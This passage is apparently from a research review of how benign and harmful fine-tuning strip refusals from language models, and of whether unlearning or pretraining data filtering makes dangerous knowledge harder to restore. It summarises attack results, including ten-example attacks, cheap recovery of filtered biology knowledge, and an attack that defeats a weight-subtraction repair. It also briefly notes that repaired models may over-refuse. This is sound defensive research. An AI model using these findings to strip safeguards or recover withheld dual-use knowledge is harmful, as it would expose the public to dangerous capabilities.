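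The LoRA results are clearer evidence because MMLU scores hardly fell in any of them. The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples still went from answering none of the harmful requests to answering 24.5% of them. Fine-tuning therefore does remove refusals selectively, but the effect is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

#### The change in curvature

The geometric evidence comes from the Fisher information matrix. As the section on curvature described, alignment made the safety Fisher about 100 times smaller in most layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became even flatter, but the largest eigenvalue for the last layer's MLP output matrix rose 11.2-fold. For science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that the training made the end of the refusal route sharp and fragile.

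The sharpening could equally result from weaker refusals. Guo and colleagues calculate their matrix from the gradients of the log-probability of fixed refusals, and these gradients grow when refusals become less probable. In the earlier single-weight model, which refuses with probability *p*, the gradient is 1 − *p* and the Fisher value is (1 − *p*)². If *p* falls only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.967, the Fisher value rises 11-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.0011. Weaker refusals do not explain why only the last layers sharpened, so the location is the more informative part of the finding.

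#### Samples with little gradient conflict

Guo and colleagues also argue that gradient conflict is not the main cause of the damage. They used two published rankings to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that should conflict least with safety. After fine-tuning on the first ranking's examples, attacks on the three Llama versions succeeded 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 63% to 83% after fine-tuning on random examples. With the second ranking's examples, attacks succeeded 62% to 71% of the time, and on one version they succeeded more often than with random examples.

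So avoiding apparent conflict reduced the damage in most cases, but much of it remained. Conflict could still explain the remaining damage, because the first ranking considers only similarity to harmful answers, which had already failed to predict the damage from Dolly, and neither ranking can detect conflict that develops later in training.

#### Patching the last layer

Guo and colleagues converted the model's internal state after each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. They took the highest score among words typical of refusal and subtracted the highest among words typical of compliance. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher. This fits the idea that fine-tuning leaves a refusal signal in place but overrides it.

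They then copied the aligned model's state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the position that produces the first word. If *m* is the difference between the two scores, the effect of a patch is

(*m* with the patch − *m* fine-tuned) / (*m* aligned − *m* fine-tuned).

Patching after the final layer gave an effect of 96.9%, and Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the final layer causes the change in behaviour. But the result would be nearly the same whichever layers fine-tuning had changed. Suppose a model has three layers and fine-tuning has altered only the first. Copying in the aligned model's state after the third layer still restores the aligned model's answer, because the only remaining step turns that state into word scores. The missing 3.1% probably comes from small changes to that step. The reverse patch, which removed the aligned model's preference for refusing,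 has the same problem.

The patches at earlier layers are more informative. Their effect grew with depth, so an aligned state from partway through the model did not fully restore the preference for refusing. Changes in the later layers could explain this. The other tokens could also explain it, because Guo and colleagues patched only one position, and later attention layers still drew on the altered states of the request.

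### Where the change begins

Cao and colleagues' probes showed the change starting earlier. At the template's last token, the models that lost refusals began to differ from the models that kept them at a point between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. In five of the eight models the difference was visible by the halfway point, although it was greatest in the last third.

One study used probes to find where the internal states had changed, while the other used the Fisher matrix to find where refusals are most sensitive to a change in the weights. Small weight changes in the middle layers could alter the internal states, and the last layers could then amplify the difference. Still, the probe results are evidence against the idea that benign fine-tuning breaks refusals only at the output.

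Lee and colleagues used a more complete patch to study deliberate attacks. They fine-tuned six models on harmful examples with LoRA, then replaced the whole output of one layer with the aligned model's output, both for the prompt and for each new word. Refusals returned abruptly once the patched layer reached a certain depth, roughly halfway through Llama-3.1-8B. Patching in states from a harmless prompt had almost no effect, so the refusals did not return just because the patch disturbed the model.

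The model refused even though the layers above the patch still contained the changes made by the attack, so this attack must have depended on the damage in the lower half. That is very different from Guo and colleagues' account, but the two studies also used different training data, fine-tuning methods and patches.

The location also depended on which weights the attack could change. When layers 0 to 5 of Llama were frozen, refusals still returned at layer 15 of 32. The attack still succeeded with layers 0 to 17 frozen, but refusals then returned only at layer 27 or 28. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to act specifically in the middle or at the end of the network.

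Freezing did change some of the answers. Across the six models, the share of answers that a judge model rated as safe even though they contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing also helped when harmful examples were rare. When 5% of Llama's training data were harmful, the frozen model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, but when the share was 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%.

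### Restoring refusals

If recognition survives and only its link to refusal is broken, refusals should be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues report that ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with words such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

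Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed opening adds no knowledge of safety, so the model must still have it. But pretrained models also continue a refusal once it has begun, so the test does not show that the model has recognised harm. The researchers also did not retrain a model that had never learned to refuse, to compare with the quick recovery from ten examples.

The repair barely changed most general scores, but in the fully fine-tuned models with 10,000 extra safety examples, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by 10.6 points in Llama and 13.0 in Qwen. The repaired models may also refuse too many harmless requests, which these general tests do not measure.

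Lee and colleagues restored refusals without any training. A defender who has both the original and the attacked model can calculate the change in each weight matrix, Δ*W*, and split it into rank components. Subtracting the two largest components from the attacked weights returned the refusal rate to between 76% and 100% in four models after short attacks that changed only the attention layers. Subtracting two random directions never raised it above 26%, although this also removed less of the total change.

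The repair was much less reliable under other conditions. On Llama, it restored only 74% of the original refusal rate when the attack also changed the MLP layers, and 35% when training lasted longer. An attack designed with the repair in mind defeated it completely. So the damage is concentrated in a few rank components only under some kinds of training.

When the researchers restored only the aligned model's refusal direction in the damaged Llama model's internal states, few refusals returned, although restoring the full aligned state had brought them back. In this model, at least, the link between recognising harm and refusing involves more than one direction.

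### Whether the findings apply to deliberate attacks

Benign fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, so training never directly adjusts the model's response to one. Harmful fine-tuning does train on such requests, and could in principle change how the model represents them. This change isn't necessary, however, because the model can learn to answer a request differently while still representing it in the same way.

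Evidence suggests that recognition also largely survives attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful instructions left its harmfulness signal at the request's last token largely unchanged. Lee and colleagues applied frozen probes at the template's last token to models trained on 100 harmful examples. AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, but with their original cutoff the probes classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of them. The scores had shifted but mostly kept their order, as Cao and colleagues also found after benign training.

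Lee and colleagues' lowest AUROC is well below both Cao and colleagues' minimum of 0.981 at this token and the result for counting words. Attacks may therefore damage recognition more than benign data does. However, the two studies used different models and prompts, and Lee and colleagues' probes were less accurate even before the attack.

Tian and colleagues, in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fitted new probes to three models after harmful fine-tuning. The probes' AUROC in the later layers stayed above 0.97, while attack success reached 97% to 98%. They point out that new probes cannot show that the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

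To test this directly, researchers could apply Cao and colleagues' frozen probes, at both positions, to copies of the same models fine-tuned on harmful data. They could then compare benign and harmful fine-tunes that comply equally often. If only the harmful ones had lost the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token, attacks would erase some of the model's recognition of harm.

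Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured how refusal itself changes during an attack. They began with a cone of refusal directions in the aligned model. If *P* projects a state *h* onto the subspace that these directions span, their alignment score is equivalent to

‖*Ph*‖ / ‖*h*‖.

In a two-dimensional example where the refusal direction is (1, 0), a harmful request with the state (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that direction. If training moves the state to (1, 4), the similarity falls to 0.24.

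Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. As attack success increased, the alignment of harmful requests fell steadily, a cone recalculated from the fine-tuned model pointed further and further away from the original, and the share of each training update that lay within the refusal subspace rose.

These trends are consistent with a weakening link between harmful requests and refusal, but the quantities changed together during one kind of training, so we can't tell which caused which. The third measure also provides little evidence about fine-tuning on benign data. Training a model to answer harmful requests should reduce refusal, so we would expect the updates to lie partly in that subspace.

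Asif and Amiri's defence is a better test of the causal claim. It freezes the weights, trains small edits to the internal states, and penalises the part of each edit in the refusal subspace. After training on the ten harmful examples, attack success on AdvBench was 0.9% for Llama, compared with 70.5% after ordinary LoRA. Accuracy on maths problems was lower, at 67% compared with 76%.

The attack success figure makes the defence look more complete than it was. It is exactly 100% minus the refusal rate, but in the same table 21% of the answers appear to have the highest harmfulness rating, 5 out of 5. The average rating of 1.85 fits this reading, since it is about the average if 21% of the answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1. So about a fifth of the answers seem to have counted as refusals even though they contained seriously harmful material.

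Tian and colleagues found 32 cases in which a Qwen coding model, after harmful fine-tuning, gave a refusal a probability of at least 0.9 at the start of its answer. In 22 of them, the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. Harmful fine-tuning can therefore leave both the recognition of harm and the opening of a refusal in place while changing the rest of the answer.

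## Does a cheap attack need knowledge the model already has?

Attacks that need little fine-tuning seem to release knowledge the model already has. If that is why they need so little, attacking a model that never acquired the harmful knowledge should take much more fine-tuning than attacking one that has it but was trained not to reveal it.

### Hidden and absent abilities

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, but the knowledge often returns quickly. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on small datasets can rapidly recover supposedly forgotten material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found this with three standard unlearning methods, and also found that methods designed to resist retraining lost much of their effect in longer attacks.

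Quick recovery alone does not prove that the knowledge was still there, because the model might have learned it quickly from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore compared models that once had an ability with models that never had it. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical "oracle" on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost the same. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its ability in Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

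A network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same oracle outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The bilingual model must therefore have relearned Korean quickly because of something its old weights still held, not because it had copied the oracle. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

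Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give an example with two weights that shows how this can happen. The model's output is *abx*, and the skill is to return *x* itself, where *x* is 1 or −1, so *ab* has to equal 1. If *a* is 0, the output is always zero, whether *b* is 1 or 0. No test of the outputs can tell these two models apart. But the gradient for *a* is proportional to *b*. When *b* is 1, a single training step of the right size sets *a* to 1 and restores the skill. When *b* is 0, both gradients are zero and gradient descent never finds it. Here *b* plays the part of the retained ability and *a* is a switch that hides it. (A real untrained network starts from random weights instead of zeros, so it can learn the skill, only more slowly.)

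### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, training a fresh student network to reproduce each model's output probabilities. The student learned the skills the unlearned model still showed, but it relearned the removed ones far more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. The benefit was smaller for one method in arithmetic, where unlearning had also damaged the skills it was supposed to spare.

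They also tried students that kept part of the old weights:

θ(student) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβ*N*,

where *N* is random noise and β sets its scale. With α at 0 the student begins as the unlearned model, and with α and β both at 1 it begins as a fresh network. As α rose, distillation took longer to repair the student, and the removed skill came back more slowly in later attacks. In the language experiment, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computing spent. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute.

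This gradual effect is good evidence that the hidden ability sits in the old weights, since destroying more of those weights removed more of the ability. The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, which Lee and colleagues had not pretrained themselves. Distillation slowed the return of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both legitimate and dangerous uses), but MMLU scores fell by 4.88 points on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, with only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

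### Filtering before pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the main larger-scale test in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents likely to contain dual-use biology. A strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8% to 9% of all documents. A weak filter did the same for most of the training, but a classifier readmitted some of the documents in the final phase. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models did not get less training.

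The standard test of this knowledge is multiple-choice, and a model can answer many of the questions without having the knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and for about a third of the questions, three other models all chose correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions. They also made a version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

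| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filters barely affected general knowledge. The filtered models also retained some knowledge of the removed field, since on multiple-choice questions they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing. An attacker had a gap of only 8 to 12 points to close. Unfamiliarity with the test format does not explain this gap, because an unfiltered and a filtered model both gained about 2 points when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, screened to exclude the removed field.

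For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which is further training that pushes the model's internal states on dangerous material away from the original ones. Before any fine-tuning, this suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text from the filtered-out field, over 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the safeguards added after pretraining.

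Benign fine-tuning gives clearer evidence about hidden knowledge. Training on Wikipedia text unrelated to the field left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This text could hardly have taught the models facts about the field, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept that knowledge.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in an accompanying passage, and the filtered models answered them well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help.

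### The cost of putting knowledge back

The 305 million tokens are far more data than ten examples, but only about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the full 10,000 steps are enough. Their estimate leaves out the cost of data. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more steps cost an attacker little, but they expect the data to be the harder part, because the public test and the datasets that go with it cost over $200,000 to make.

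In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues reported the closest replication outside ordinary language. They pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights to predict missing parts of protein sequences, and withheld one class of proteins from the training data. Withholding these proteins lowered performance more in the larger models. Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins restored the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, this fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79 and used about 0.2% to 0.4% as much compute as pretraining, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

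The computing required did rise with size, from at most 4.6 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations) in a model with 650 million weights to at least 14 in the one with 3 billion. However, each token takes 4.1 times as much computing in the larger model. The ranges that Maiwald and colleagues give imply that the larger model needed between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many tokens, so the increase may come entirely from the extra computing per token. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

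In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from the pretraining data of language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Here too, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At the largest size, removing whole documents left the model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens reduced that fraction to less than one seven-thousandth. Maiwald and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights.

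Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning. Undoing the document filter took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning, and undoing the strictest token filter took 13 times as many. Knowledge filtered out of the training data was therefore harder to restore than knowledge hidden by unlearning, though only modestly harder with the document filter.

The two scaling studies seem to conflict. As model size increased, the share of pretraining needed for recovery fell in the language models but rose in the protein models. One likely reason is that Rathi and Radford pretrained larger models on more data, so the share was taken of a larger total, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of data for every model.

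### Absence does not settle the cost

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that two models missing the same knowledge can need very different amounts of training to attack, so missing knowledge is not the only factor. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text. In some models, they also took one training step in every 50 that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

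| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the training needed to learn medicine by 20, though neither model had learned from the removed documents in the ordinary way. Suppression must therefore have left the weights in a state that made medicine harder to learn. O'Brien and colleagues had tried adding something different to filtering, training on false statements about the removed field, but found no convincing improvement.

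The figures for filtering alone are also thousands of times smaller than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The two studies define recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, which takes little data, while answering questions about rare facts requires learning those facts. Even so, 0.10 million tokens is about the length of a novel, much more text than the ten examples that can remove refusals.

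Rosati and colleagues challenge the interpretation of *Deep Ignorance*. They converted the released models into forms that give exactly the same outputs but learn at different speeds, then trained them on questions from the removed field. The table gives accuracy after 293 training steps, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
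| Unfiltered, slower form | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, faster form | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The results are too weak to support their conclusion that the filtered models' resistance is an artefact of how the weights represent the model. A model can answer the training questions accurately by memorising them. On new questions, the faster filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, though three runs are too few to be sure of a gap that size. A fair comparison would also put both models in their fastest form, since an attacker could presumably speed up the unfiltered one too. Finally, the test ran for only 293 steps of plain gradient descent, compared with the original 10,000.

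The results show that the number of steps to recovery depends on more than how much knowledge is missing. In another experiment by Rosati and colleagues, a very small model that had never learned a task picked it up in about 75 steps, while one that had learned the task and then had it removed needed about 252. This is the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found, although the two small models also differed in their other skills. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attack, but object to treating absent information as a guarantee against one.

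### Knowledge and conduct

None of the models in the main *Deep Ignorance* test had learned to refuse, because O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction tuning. They therefore measured how quickly a model gains knowledge rather than how quickly it stops refusing. The difference matters a great deal for many harmful requests, because writing a threatening letter or a racist joke takes no rare facts. It takes only fluent language and a general understanding of people, and no filter could remove those and leave the model useful.

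O'Brien and colleagues studied this kind of behaviour in two chat models from an earlier study, each with 1.7 billion weights. One had been pretrained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. After both were fine-tuned on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model proved only slightly more resistant, and it was much easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. The researchers suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not against general tendencies such as complying with harmful requests. Two small models are too little evidence to establish this, but it is consistent with the finding that attacks remove refusals across many subjects at once.

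A model also does not need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model pretrained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and seldom refused anything else. The model pretrained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones, which would be enough for refusal.

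They did not try to remove these refusals, which would be the most direct test of whether knowledge affects how long refusals last. Researchers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same refusal training, check that they refuse equally often, and fine-tune both on a few harmful examples from fields other than medicine. If both stopped refusing medical questions equally quickly, the missing knowledge would have made the answers worse without making the refusals last longer. If the filtered model kept refusing for longer, that would mean refusals are easy to remove partly because the model has the knowledge to answer well.

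### Which weights the attack changes

The evidence here most clearly supports an assumption that several of the rival views share, which is that a cheap attack exposes abilities the model has kept. The wrapper experiments also supported this on a small scale. A cheap attack may need those abilities to be present, but their presence doesn't explain how the attack releases them. The safety behaviour might depend on a few safety-critical weights, a small change spread across the whole network, or a strong preference for certain opening words. Removing any of these would expose the same knowledge.

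The results on learning speed fit the curvature view in one respect, since they show that the geometry of the weights affects training even when the outputs are identical. They do not test its central claim, that training on harmless data bends towards the directions that safety depends on. Lee and colleagues' noise experiments also do not show where the hidden ability is located, because the researchers shrank every weight by the same proportion and added noise throughout the network. Future experiments could connect the two questions by damaging only the safety-critical weights, or only an equal number of random weights, before distilling, and comparing how quickly the removed skill returns.
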